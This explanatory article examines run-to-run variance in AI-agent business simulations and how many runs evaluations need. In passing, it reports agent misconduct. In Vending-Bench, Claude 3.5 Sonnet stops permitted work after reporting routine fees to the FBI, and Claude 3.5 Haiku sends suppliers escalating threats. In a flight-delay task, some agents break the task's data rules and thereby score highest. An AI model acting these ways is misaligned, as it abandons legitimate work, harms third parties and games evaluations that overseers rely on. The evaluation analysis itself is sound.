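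The suppliers were harder to keep the same between runs. If a language model makes all of a supplier's decisions, its prices can change, and a persuasive agent may talk it into selling below cost. Fan and colleagues therefore have a program decide the price, any concession, and whether to accept an offer or walk away. A language model then puts that decision into words. If it writes the wrong price, the software refuses the deal. An agent that makes the same offers in the same order gets the same decisions every time.

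On the market's side, only the wording of the messages and the delivery times that suppliers advertise can still vary. Even so, GPT-5.5's five runs averaged 702,000 yuan with a standard deviation of 689,000, and two of them went bankrupt. If those two ended with about nothing, the other three averaged about 1.17 million yuan with a standard deviation of roughly 360,000, so most of the spread comes from the gap between the bankrupt runs and the rest.

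Some other models in the same market were much steadier. GPT-5.6 Sol's standard deviation was 22 percent of its average of 1.43 million yuan, and Kimi K2.6's was 20 percent of its average of 70,000 yuan. For Claude Opus 4.6, which also went bankrupt twice, the figure was 103 percent. All of these models faced the same demand formula and supplier program, so the spread must depend heavily on the agent.

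Fan and colleagues go further, attributing a difference in outcome entirely to the agent's policy "rather than to chance". This is reasonable for the gap between two models' true averages, because neither model had an easier market, but not for the gap between two runs of one model. GPT-5.5 had the same weights, instructions and tools in all five runs, so its policy was the same in the runs that went bankrupt and in those that made a fortune. The runs differed in the actions it sampled from that policy, and that sampling is also chance. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this elsewhere when they mention "policy sampling noise" in their measure of how well agents avoid fraud.

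The whole distribution of results, including how often the agent goes bankrupt, is a property of the agent, but five runs are a small sample from it. Although GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in 40 percent of its runs in this market, its true bankruptcy rate could easily be 15 percent or 70 percent.

The suppliers' wording may also explain some of the differences. About a quarter of the suppliers are frauds, and some of them can be detected only from what they write, so different wording could change whether the agent falls for one. For 15 of the 18 models, the share of spending that went to fraudulent suppliers had a standard deviation larger than its mean. But that share depends on only a few orders, so it would vary a lot even if the wording never changed.

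The timing of GPT-5.5's bankruptcies suggests that its own decisions are the more likely cause. Both came on day 17, before any money from sales had arrived. In one, the agent used up almost all of its 100,000 yuan in three days, leaving it on January 3 with less than its daily operating cost of 460 yuan. A different delivery date is unlikely to explain that. A researcher could settle the question by holding the agent's token draws fixed and varying only the suppliers' wording, then doing the reverse. Fan and colleagues did not run that test.

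### Repeating a market full of rivals

In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) ran some markets on different seeds and repeated others on the same seed, which makes it possible to estimate both parts of the variance. In each market, eight companies start with $500,000 in cash each and compete for the same customers for 500 simulated days. The nine participants are eight language models and a simple program called Rule CEO. Each market leaves one of them out, so there are nine possible lineups.

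In the main experiment, Yan and colleagues ran all nine lineups on three seeds (11, 29 and 47). They then ran each lineup twice more on seed 11. A company's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus what it started with. The table lists five participants' scores on seed 11, in thousands of dollars, each averaged over the eight lineups that included the participant.

| Participant | Main run | First repeat | Second repeat |
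|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.1 | 55.0 | 105.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.2 | 17.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | −20.4 | 26.1 | −51.6 |
| Rule CEO | −61.7 | −54.8 | −50.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −318.4 | −176.3 | −195.3 |

The average scores from the three seed-11 runs put all nine participants in the same order as in the main experiment, although some swapped places within single runs. The scores were less stable than the ranking. Qwen 3.8 Max made a loss in the main run, a profit in the first repeat and a larger loss in the second. Its average of $8,040 across the main experiment, one of only three positive averages, is therefore weak evidence that it would usually make money.

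Rule CEO follows a fixed policy without a language model, so it has no token draws or near-ties. Its average still moved by more than $11,000 between repeats of the same seed, because its rivals behaved differently and changed how many customers were left for it. When several agents share a market, each agent's behavior can change the others' results from run to run, as can the behavior of a supplier played by a language model.

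Yan and colleagues also measured how each model affects each of its rivals by comparing the rival's score when the model was present with its score when Rule CEO took the model's place. The 56 resulting effects are unstable across repeats. On seed 11, the presence of Gemini 3.8 Flash raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about $40,000 in the main run and by $452,000 in the first repeat, but lowered it by about $5,000 in the second.

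Each effect was measured five times, three times in the main experiment and twice in the repeats. Only four of the 56 effects had an average larger than their standard deviation. Yan and colleagues call these four "comparatively stable" and say that the cut-off is not a significance test. If none of the models had any real effect on its rivals, and the five measurements were independent and followed a bell curve, about 9 percent of the effects, or five of the 56, would pass by chance. The count of four therefore gives no reason to believe that any particular one of these effects is real.

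Applying the variance formula to the same 56 effects gives a rough estimate of how much each source of variation contributes. The three measurements on seed 11 vary only because of luck within a seed, while the three on different seeds also vary because the worlds differ. Averaged over all the effects, the variance on seed 11 is 74 percent of the variance across seeds. About three quarters of the variation therefore seems to come from the agents' behavior within a fixed world, and about a quarter from the choice of world. The estimate is rough because only one seed was repeated and because the 56 effects come from the same few markets, so they are not independent. It also concerns differences between scores rather than the scores themselves. Still, it suggests that fixing the seed removes only a small part of the luck in a simulation like this one.

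### Intraclass correlation

The variance formula works for any kind of group, not only seeds. With groups of runs by the same model, or of attempts at the same task, the share of the total variance that lies between groups has a name, the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) ranges from 0 to 1. If the groups are tasks, an ICC of 1 means the agent always passes or always fails any given task, so repeat runs add no information. An ICC of 0 means the tasks are all equally hard for the agent, and which ones it passes depends only on chance.

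Mustahsan and colleagues proposed this measure for agent evaluations in 2025. They found, according to Bjarnason and colleagues, that stability varied with task complexity and model capability. In Bjarnason and colleagues' own experiment, Devstral-2 in nano-agent was both stronger and more predictable than DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, which fits that finding. Devstral-2 solved 63.5 percent of the tasks and DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent. The spread of their scores implies an ICC of roughly 0.7 for Devstral-2 and roughly 0.5 for DeepSWE-preview.

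For business simulations, it makes more sense to treat models as the groups. The ICC then indicates how well a single run distinguishes one model from another. In E-Commerce Bench, the published averages and standard deviations give an ICC of about 0.7, so roughly 30 percent of the variance is between runs of the same model, slightly less than the 35 percent in Business Arena.

These figures depend heavily on which models are compared. GPT-5.6 Sol earned far more than any other model in E-Commerce Bench, and the ICC is about 0.7 with it included but about 0.45 for the other 17 models alone. For two models with similar averages, the ICC would be much lower than for the whole field, so a single run of each would be very weak evidence of which is better.

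The ICC also pools the within-model variance, which hides how much it differs between models. GPT-5.5 alone accounts for more than half of the within-model variance in E-Commerce Bench. A buyer who saw only the ICC of 0.7 and the average scores might conclude that the models were fairly consistent and choose GPT-5.5 for its third-highest average, without learning that it went bankrupt in two of its five runs.

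## Why does a small difference end in profit in one run and ruin in another?

Many differences between runs start out small, such as an order placed a day earlier or a slightly better price. They grow because a business reinvests its profits and because an agent's later decisions build on its earlier mistakes. Bankruptcy can then make a temporary setback permanent, and a longer run has more chances to end in bankruptcy.

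### Growth on top of growth

A business that reinvests its profits grows by a percentage, so its gains earn further gains. If it grows at a rate g per day, its balance after n days is

final balance = opening balance × (1 + g)ⁿ

An agent's balance might grow by 0.6 percent a day in one run and 0.8 percent in another, perhaps because the agent pays its suppliers slightly less in the second. After 30 days, the balances are 1.20 and 1.27 times the opening balance, a difference few people would notice. After 365 days, they are about 8.9 and 18.3 times the opening balance.

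For the same reason, early losses cost more than later ones. In the slower run, $100 lost on the first day would have grown to about $890 by the end of the year.

Compounding also makes the results lopsided. Three runs that grow by 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 percent a day end the year with 4.3, 12.8 and 37.8 times their opening balance. The growth rates are evenly spaced, but the best run finishes above the middle one by 25 times the opening balance, and the worst finishes below it by 8.5 times. The best run pulls the mean up to 18.3, well above the median of 12.8.

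In a real run, the growth rate changes from day to day, so the final balance is the product of many daily factors and its logarithm is a sum. A sum of many small independent effects tends to follow a bell curve. The balance itself then follows what statisticians call a log-normal distribution, in which

mean = median × exp(σ² / 2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the final balance. The mean is 13 percent above the median when σ is 0.5 and 65 percent above it when σ is 1.

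Small differences in growth could produce the spreads between runs in E-Commerce Bench. Fan and colleagues compared the best and worst of five runs for each of the 14 models that never went bankrupt. A steady gap of 0.28 percentage points in daily growth would be enough to produce the median best-to-worst ratio of 2.76. The largest ratio, 57, would take a gap of about 1.1 points a day. It came from Qwen 3.7 Max, whose runs ended between 6,290 and 358,790 yuan.

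But growth can't compound forever, and in E-Commerce Bench it slowed after the first quarter of the year. Each store and product category has limited demand, so adding similar products mostly takes sales from existing ones. On one busy promotion day, these limits cut the expected sales of a single accessory from 128 units to nine.

The vending machine in the original Vending-Bench runs out of room to grow even sooner. It has only 12 slots, and once they hold the right products, most extra profit stays in the bank. The balance then grows by a roughly constant dollar amount each day instead of by a percentage. This probably helps explain why strong models' results vary less between runs in Vending-Bench than in CEO-Bench, where the startup can keep spending on advertising and product development.

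### A cash shortage that ends the run

A bankrupt run cannot recover, so a cash shortage that would otherwise have lasted two weeks can end the business. Probability theorists call a state that a process cannot leave, such as bankruptcy here, an absorbing state.

A profitable company can still run short of cash, because it pays for stock long before its customers' money arrives. In E-Commerce Bench, the agent pays for an order in full as soon as it agrees on a price with the supplier. After the agent sells and ships the goods, the platform holds the customers' money for nine days before releasing it to an online wallet. The agent must transfer the money to its bank account before spending it. In one example from Fan and colleagues, the agent pays 2,447 yuan for 40 accessories on the first day and receives the first cash from them on day 16. The company goes bankrupt if its bank account stays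 negative for ten days in a row.

January was therefore a dangerous month. No run had any money in its wallet before day 15, and 49 of the 90 runs had their lowest bank balance of the year in January. The two GPT-5.5 runs that went bankrupt on day 17 had sold nothing. Counting back ten days shows that their accounts must have gone negative around day 8, so both had spent their 100,000 yuan in about a week.

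The published averages imply that GPT-5.5's three successful runs were never overdrawn at a morning check. Whether a run ended in ruin or a large profit seems to have depended mostly on how much cash the agent kept during its first week.

Of the 90 runs, 17 were overdrawn on at least one morning. Ten of those went bankrupt and seven recovered. One Claude Opus 4.6 run survived 15 overdrawn mornings because they never came ten in a row. On 66 of the 177 overdrawn mornings, the shortfall was easily avoidable because the wallet already held enough to cover it. The software warns the agent about the ten-day rule, but no tool shows how many of the ten days have passed.

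Whether a cash shortage ends a run also depends on the simulation's rules. GPT-5.6 Sol never went bankrupt in E-Commerce Bench, but its average of 1.4 overdrawn mornings, with a standard deviation of 1.7, implies that three of its five runs were overdrawn, for one, two and four mornings. CEO-Bench would have ended all three, because its company fails as soon as cash drops below zero. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in two of its three CEO-Bench runs. E-Commerce Bench's ten days of grace may explain part of the contrast, though the businesses differ in many other ways and an agent facing the stricter rule might keep more cash.

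Holding more cash would make bankruptcy less likely but would slow growth somewhat. Three models kept more than 15,000 yuan in the bank throughout every run, and they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh of 18. The two biggest earners, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had the smallest cash buffers of the 14 models that never went bankrupt, with lowest balances averaging about 700 and 1,300 yuan.

Fan and colleagues conclude that a large buffer "buys survival and caps growth." That is plausible, since idle cash earns nothing, but a comparison between different models is weak evidence for it because a model that finds few good deals will also have more cash left over. A better test would be to tell the same model to keep different amounts in reserve and to run each version many times.

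Some bankrupt companies would have failed even with more time. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus opened four stores on the first day and soon spent three fifths of its money on stock. It sold only 1,428 units in 130 days, and half of its 24 purchase orders went to fraudulent suppliers. Its bank account went negative on May 2. The day before the ten-day limit ran out, it closed three stores and sold their stock, but this raised too little. Its wallet never held more than about 1,600 yuan during those ten days, so a transfer would not have helped either.

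Backlund and Petersson varied the safety margin in the original Vending-Bench by changing GPT-4o mini's opening balance and daily fee, with five runs of each version. Starting with $100 instead of $500 sharply reduced the number of items sold. Starting with $2,500 seemed to raise it slightly, but the results varied too much to be sure. With a fee of $5 a day instead of $2, every run ended before day 100. Removing the fee did not increase sales, because the agent often just kept waiting for the next day.

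A rare bankruptcy pulls the mean below the median, but if most runs fail, the median run is a failure and the mean is higher than the median. In the original Vending-Bench, four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within days without a sale, while the fifth did well. The mean net worth was $571.85, although the median run ended with less than its starting $500.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

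In the original Vending-Bench, many failed runs began with the same small mistake about delivery. When the agent orders stock, it receives an email with the expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumes the goods have arrived and tells its sub-agent, a second AI agent that handles the physical jobs, to put them in the machine. But the goods may not arrive until later in the day, so the restocking fails. The agent could recover by waiting for the delivery email or checking the storage again.

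In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead treated the failed restocking as a breakdown of the whole system. It also wrote that ten days without sales would end the simulation, when the actual condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It searched for a support team that did not exist and announced that the business had closed. When the $2 daily fee continued, it reported the charges to the FBI as theft, then refused to do any more work. The company still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

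The same mistake had different consequences in other runs. In its worst run, o3-mini began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness could not carry out, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and then accused the supplier of keeping its money. It sent a threatening email every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

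Backlund and Petersson found that such runs rarely recovered, but one of Gemini 2.0 Flash's did. By message 245, the model had declared that the business had failed. Later, while writing a story about an agent in its own position, it checked its inbox and noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock. It sent the sub-agent back to the machine and made some sales, more than 800 messages after it had given up.

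Once a model has written that the business has failed, that statement can influence its next action as much as a real email from a supplier. Researchers call it "self-conditioning" when a model's earlier errors make further errors more likely.

Sinha, Arun, Goel and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that something similar to self-conditioning appeared in about 20 percent of failed attempts at GAIA, an agent test with questions that require research and tools. The figure was 33 percent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48 percent on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks.

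The researchers made these estimates by reading the attempts by hand, and they acknowledge that judging whether a step is correct is subjective on such tasks. A hard task may also cause two errors in a row without the first causing the second. A better test of causation would insert an error into the history of some runs, leave it out of otherwise identical ones, and compare what the agent does next.

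A full memory does not seem to be the main cause of the vending-machine failures. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model stopped making sales with the day its memory filled up. Across nine models, the correlation was only 0.167. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled up, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before.

The harness may affect how long a mistake lasts. In CEO-Bench, it clears the agent's history at the start of every simulated week and keeps only the instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit. Clearing the history might stop a run of bad decisions, but any false conclusion the agent has written in the file will carry over. Chen and colleagues chose this design because other harnesses did not manage long histories reliably, and they did not test its effect on repeated errors.

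Newer models may also be better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read samples of failed attempts by an older GPT-4 model and a newer model. The newer model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating a failed action. But agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information themselves, and running a business often involves both.

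### A small risk repeated every day

Even an agent that rarely makes a serious mistake has many days on which to make one. If the chance of ruin is h each day, regardless of what happened before, the chance of ruin within n days is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

An event with a 0.1 percent chance of happening each day has about a 31 percent chance of happening at least once in a year. Halving the daily chance reduces the yearly chance to about 17 percent.

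The hazard rate is the chance that a run which has not yet failed will fail at a given moment. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that this rate is roughly constant for AI agents. Ord used results that Kwa and colleagues had collected on 170 tasks at METR, a research organization that tests AI agents. They measured each task's length by how long a person takes to do it.

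With a constant hazard rate, success declines with length in the same way that a radioactive material decays:

chance of success = 2^(−t / T)

Here t is the length of the task and T is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that manages a day's work half the time would manage two days' work a quarter of the time. It would succeed 99 percent of the time on tasks about one seventieth as long as its half-life.

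The model fits the data fairly well. It predicts that the tasks an agent can do with 80 percent reliability are about a third as long as those it can do with 50 percent reliability. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of steps in which any failed step ruins the whole task, which would mean agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

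Ord changed position in the 2026 paper *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting that agents probably become less likely to fail as a task continues. But the average risk can also fall when no agent's risk changes. If half of all runs have a 1 percent daily chance of ruin and the other half 0.1 percent, the average on the first day is 0.55 percent. After a year, most of the riskier runs have failed, and the average among the survivors is 0.13 percent.

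*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the METR success curves cannot distinguish these two explanations, but that repeated runs can help. If the hazard rate is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at an equally difficult two-hour task, so the chance that both short attempts succeed should equal the chance that the long one does. If both short attempts succeed more often than that, the risk must be rising during the task.

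Zhao found this sign of rising risk for the five strongest models in METR's older data. The newer data gave a mixed result, and the sign disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. No model showed clear evidence of falling risk. Zhao also points out that longer tasks may be harder for agents than the human times suggest, which would produce the same pattern.

Business simulations allow a more direct test because they record the day each company failed. The survival times Chen and colleagues published are enough to estimate when each of the 25 bankruptcies in CEO-Bench happened.

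| Simulated days | Companies running at the start | Bankruptcies | Share that went bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 48 | 4 | 8% |
| 101–200 | 44 | 11 | 25% |
| 201–300 | 33 | 5 | 15% |
| 301–400 | 28 | 3 | 11% |
| 401–500 | 25 | 2 | 8% |

A constant hazard rate that left the same number of survivors would give about 14 percent in every row. The later fall may only mean that the weaker models had already gone bankrupt. But this cannot explain the rise after day 100, because if each run had a constant hazard rate, mixing safer and riskier runs could only make the combined rate fall. The rise is more likely due to the opening $1 million, since most agents needed more than 100 days to lose it. The numbers are small, though, and three of the four earliest bankruptcies were Grok 4.20 runs.

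GPT-5.5's results in E-Commerce Bench are also hard to explain with a constant daily risk of bankruptcy. If the risk were constant, two bankruptcies during the year would both fall within the first 17 days only about 0.4 percent of the time. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because GPT-5.5 is the most striking case among 18 models.

The risk of ruin therefore seems to depend more on how much cash the company has left than on how many days have passed. The recoveries fit this explanation too. In Ord's chain, one failed step ruins the whole task, but most mistakes in a business only cost money, and a company with enough cash can carry on. A daily risk of 0.1 percent still illustrates how small risks add up, but an agent's actual risk may be much higher in January than in June.

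### Do longer runs spread further apart?

Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to have more variance. Since two attempts usually diverge almost at once, a longer task would give the difference more time to grow. But they did not compare tasks of different lengths, and they left longer tasks for future work.

Whether they are right depends on what happens to a difference after it appears. The table shows four simple cases for a run of n days.

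| Effect of a difference | Spread in dollars | Spread relative to average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Adds to the balance once | Grows with √n | Shrinks with √n |
| Repeats every day | Grows with n | Stays the same |
| Compounds through reinvestment | Grows faster than profit | Grows |
| Fades as the runs converge | Levels off | Shrinks |

In the first case, a longer run can give a more predictable result. If an agent earns $30 a day on average, and its daily results are independent with a standard deviation of $40, its profit after 30 days averages $900 with a standard deviation of about $219, or 24 percent of the average. After 365 days, its profit averages $10,950 with a standard deviation of about $764, or 7 percent.

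An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes moves from the second case toward the first. If it has been paying a supplier too much, finding a cheaper one prevents further losses but doesn't recover the money already lost. For the two balances to converge, the run that is behind must also grow faster than the one ahead. Limited demand can cause this, because the richer company runs out of good ways to spend its money first.

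If one tenth of the gap disappears each day and each day's luck adds random variation with a standard deviation of $100, the spread levels off at about $229. If none of the gap disappeared, the spread would reach $1,910 after a year.

The existing results do not settle which case is most realistic. The strongest models have fairly narrow relative spreads in Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a full year, while many models vary more in the 30 trading days of Business Arena. A long run therefore need not produce a wide spread, but the two simulated businesses differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of length.

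Chen and colleagues shortened CEO-Bench by nine tenths, to 50 days, and every model they tested still finished with less cash than it started with. To find out how the length affects the spread of outcomes, a researcher would need to run the same agent many times at several lengths. The agent should know the length in advance, because a company that closes in 50 days has less reason to invest.

Researchers could also calculate the spread on each day of existing runs, as long as they include the bankrupt ones. Fan and colleagues plotted the average assets of only the runs still going, so GPT-5.5's average rose when its two bankrupt runs dropped out.

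## How many runs does an evaluation need?

The number of runs an evaluation needs depends on the question and on how widely the results vary. In E-Commerce Bench, five runs of each model are enough to show that GPT-5.6 Sol earns more than Claude Fable 5. Showing whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.5 earns more on average would take nearly 400 runs of each, assuming the published figures are close to the truth. To be 95 percent confident that an agent goes bankrupt less than 5 percent of the time, we need 59 runs without a bankruptcy.

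### Estimating an average

An agent's true average is the figure its mean would settle on after a very large number of runs. From a few runs, a researcher can calculate a 95 percent confidence interval, a range that should contain the true average for 95 percent of the samples someone might draw. With many runs, the interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With only a few, the standard deviation is itself uncertain, so statisticians replace 1.96 with a larger number t, which depends on the number of runs:

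interval = mean ± t × standard deviation / √n

For five runs t is 2.78, and 2.78 / √5 is 1.24. The interval therefore extends 1.24 standard deviations either side of the mean.

| Runs | t | Half-width of the interval, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 2.01 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.20 |

The first few extra runs help the most. Going from three runs to five halves the width of the 95 percent confidence interval, but halving it again takes about eight more. An interval calculated with the multiplier 1.96 contains the true average only 88 percent of the time with five runs and 81 percent with three, even if the results are normally distributed.

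The five invented vending-machine balances from the first section had a mean of $7,000 and a standard deviation of about $4,470. The 95 percent confidence interval for the mean runs from about $1,450 to $12,550, which is too wide to tell us much about the agent. If the standard deviation is 30 percent of the mean, which is typical of a fairly steady model, it takes 35 to 40 runs to estimate the mean to within 10 percent.

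Fan and colleagues published five runs per model, which give an interval for the average of 1.04 to 1.82 million yuan for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.57 to 1.04 million for Fable 5, and −153,000 to 1.56 million for GPT-5.5. An average as low as −153,000 yuan is impossible, because a run ends after ten overdrawn mornings. GPT-5.5 had two bankruptcies and three large profits, and results that lopsided don't suit this kind of interval.

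### Comparing two models

Before comparing two models, a researcher has to accept some risk of two errors. One is reporting a difference when there is none, and researchers usually limit the chance of this to 5 percent. The other is missing a real difference. The chance of detecting a real difference is called the test's power, and researchers often aim for 80 percent.

The number of runs follows in three steps:

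1. With n runs of each model, the standard error of the difference between the two means is √((σ_A² + σ_B²) / n), where σ_A and σ_B are the models' standard deviations.
2. To keep false alarms to 5 percent, the researcher counts a difference as real only if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors.
3. The observed difference will be above or below the true difference Δ by chance. For it to pass the threshold 80 percent of the time, Δ has to be a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.8 standard errors in all.

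Setting Δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

runs per model = 7.84 × (σ_A² + σ_B²) / Δ²

Detecting a difference half as large therefore takes four times as many runs. The table applies the formula to Fan and colleagues' figures, in thousands of yuan.

| Comparison | Means | Standard deviations | Difference | Runs of each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 | 1,431 and 805 | 314 and 188 | 626 | about 3 |
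| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 805 and 702 | 188 and 689 | 103 | about 380 |

The formula assumes the standard deviations are known. A researcher with three runs has to estimate them from those runs, and correcting for that raises the first answer to four or five. Fan and colleagues' five runs were therefore about enough.

The formula for the standard deviation also affects the answer. Fan and colleagues' leaderboard lists a standard deviation of 616 for GPT-5.5, calculated by dividing by the number of runs. They note that dividing by one less than the number of runs gives 689. Using 616 would lower the second answer to about 310.

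*From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), a paper on AI agents that test computer security, recommends Welch's t-test for this kind of comparison because it doesn't assume that the two models' results vary equally. By this test, a difference as large as the published one between GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −740,000 to +950,000 yuan. This interval includes zero, but the two models may still differ. The same paper warns that a test on few runs may have too little power to detect a real difference.

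With an interval that wide, the true gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could also be far from 103,000 yuan, so 380 runs is a rough estimate. It makes more sense to base the number of runs on the smallest difference that would change a decision. A shop owner who would switch models only for an extra 200,000 yuan a year would need about 100 runs of each.

Nearly all of the uncertainty in this comparison comes from GPT-5.5, so it should get most of the runs. Dividing the runs in proportion to the standard deviations, with about 450 for GPT-5.5 and 120 for Fable 5, cuts the total from about 750 to 570 without reducing statistical power.

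Comparing models with similar averages can take even more runs. In Business Arena, the averages for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 were less than $5,000 apart, with standard deviations of $47,185 and $34,141. Confirming a difference that small would take about 1,200 runs of each model, although few people would care about it.

The difference in bankruptcy risk between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 may be much easier to establish than the difference in average earnings. The same formula works for bankruptcy rates, with p(1 − p) as the variance of a yes-or-no outcome that has probability p. If GPT-5.5's true bankruptcy rate in E-Commerce Bench were 40 percent and Fable 5's were 5 percent, 20 to 25 runs of each model would probably be enough to detect the difference.

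### How many runs do coding agents need?

Bjarnason and colleagues used the same formula to calculate how many times to run SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks. They used the smallest, middle and largest standard deviations from their own experiments. The table shows how many complete runs of the test each agent needs for 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

| Improvement to detect | Standard deviation 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
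|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Stricter standards require more passes. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent increases the number of passes needed to detect a one-point improvement at the middle standard deviation from 36 to 77. Raising the power from 80 to 95 percent increases the number needed to detect a two-point improvement from nine to 15.

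The table is based on a known standard deviation, so its smallest numbers are too low for a researcher who has to estimate it from the same data. One pass can't provide an estimate, and a five-point improvement at the middle standard deviation would require three passes instead of two for that researcher.

Bjarnason and colleagues also assumed that an agent's total scores follow a bell curve. They tested this for 12 setups and found no clear departure from it in 11, although with ten scores per setup they could detect only a large departure. The assumption is reasonable for a total over 500 tasks but much less safe for the final balance of one business.

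Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied a case closer to a business simulation, with one task and a continuous score. They gave each agent a working program that predicts which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late, and told it to improve the program. They scored each resulting program on a million flights the agent had never seen. The score, AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The original program scored 0.7148.

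Almost every run improved the program, but the agents were hard to tell apart. The six pairings of agent and model, with 52 runs each, had averages within 0.0095 of one another, while the standard deviation within a typical pairing was 0.0107. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time.

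They estimated how many runs it would take to detect some of the differences they had seen, using 16 × standard deviation² / difference². This is the earlier formula with two equal standard deviations and 15.68 rounded up to 16.

| Difference to detect | Size | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model against a smaller one from the same family | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Two agents using the larger model | 0.0067 | 39 |
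| Two agents using the smaller model | 0.0039 | 113 |

The two agent rows use the widest gap on each model, which Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka picked after seeing the results. The widest of several observed gaps tends to be wider than the true one, so the number of runs needed is probably higher than these rows show. Both rows also come from a single task, and other tasks may have more or less spread.

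A team that wants only one good program needs far fewer runs. Making three attempts and keeping the best one that obeyed the rules raised the median score by 0.0081, almost as much as the larger model did. The team can do this because it can check every program before using any of them, whereas someone running a real shop can't repeat a year and keep the best result.

Small samples also miss rare behavior. In 10 of the 312 runs with the original two models, the agent broke the task's rules on how to use the data, and those 10 runs included the seven highest scores. At that rate, five runs would have an 85 percent chance of including no rule-breaking.

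### How many clean runs rule out frequent bankruptcy?

If an agent's chance of bankruptcy is p, it gets through n independent runs without one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after n clean runs, we set this probability to 5 percent and solve for p:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the bankruptcy rate, at 95 percent confidence |
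|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

For more than about 20 runs, 3/n is a good approximation. Five clean runs do not exclude a true rate of 45 percent, because an agent that went bankrupt 45 percent of the time would still survive five runs in a row about one time in 20. But they do not suggest that the true rate is anywhere near that high.

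Three models survived all their runs of CEO-Bench, but each had only three runs, so the upper limit on each model's failure rate is 63 percent. The ten leading models in Vending-Bench 2 had 50 runs in total without a bankruptcy, which would put the limit at 5.8 percent if they all had the same rate. But these ten were chosen for their high averages, so the true limit is higher.

One bankruptcy in a small sample is just as hard to interpret. Fable 5 went bankrupt in one of its three CEO-Bench runs, a result compatible with a true bankruptcy rate of anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent.

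A researcher who wants to certify that an agent's bankruptcy rate is below 5 percent could require 59 runs without a bankruptcy, but this would reject many good agents. An agent with a true rate of 1 percent would pass only 55 percent of the time. Allowing one bankruptcy in 93 runs gives the same assurance, and the same agent would pass 76 percent of the time. The researcher has to choose between the two tests before starting, because extending the test only after a failure gives the agent a second chance that is not included in the calculation. Whether 5 percent is low enough depends on how much harm a bankruptcy would do.

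### Why the usual error bars fail

Most published error bars rely on the central limit theorem: the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve, even if the individual results do not. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends this approach for tests with many questions. The approach works less well with a handful of runs, and the theorem doesn't give a minimum number of runs.

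In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) generated 80,000 artificial sets of 3 to 100 pass-or-fail results and checked how often various intervals contained the true pass rate. The usual intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 results, the usual 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for yes-or-no results. The Wilson interval is a corrected version of the usual formula. The Bayesian interval is calculated by assuming that every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, then updating that assumption with the results. They consider a third method, the exact or Clopper-Pearson interval, to be safe but wider than necessary. The table applies all four methods to observed bankruptcy counts.

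| Bankruptcies | Usual formula | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 52% | 0% to 43% | 0% to 46% |
| 1 of 3 | −20% to 87% | 1% to 91% | 6% to 79% | 7% to 81% |
| 2 of 5 | −3% to 83% | 5% to 85% | 12% to 77% | 12% to 78% |

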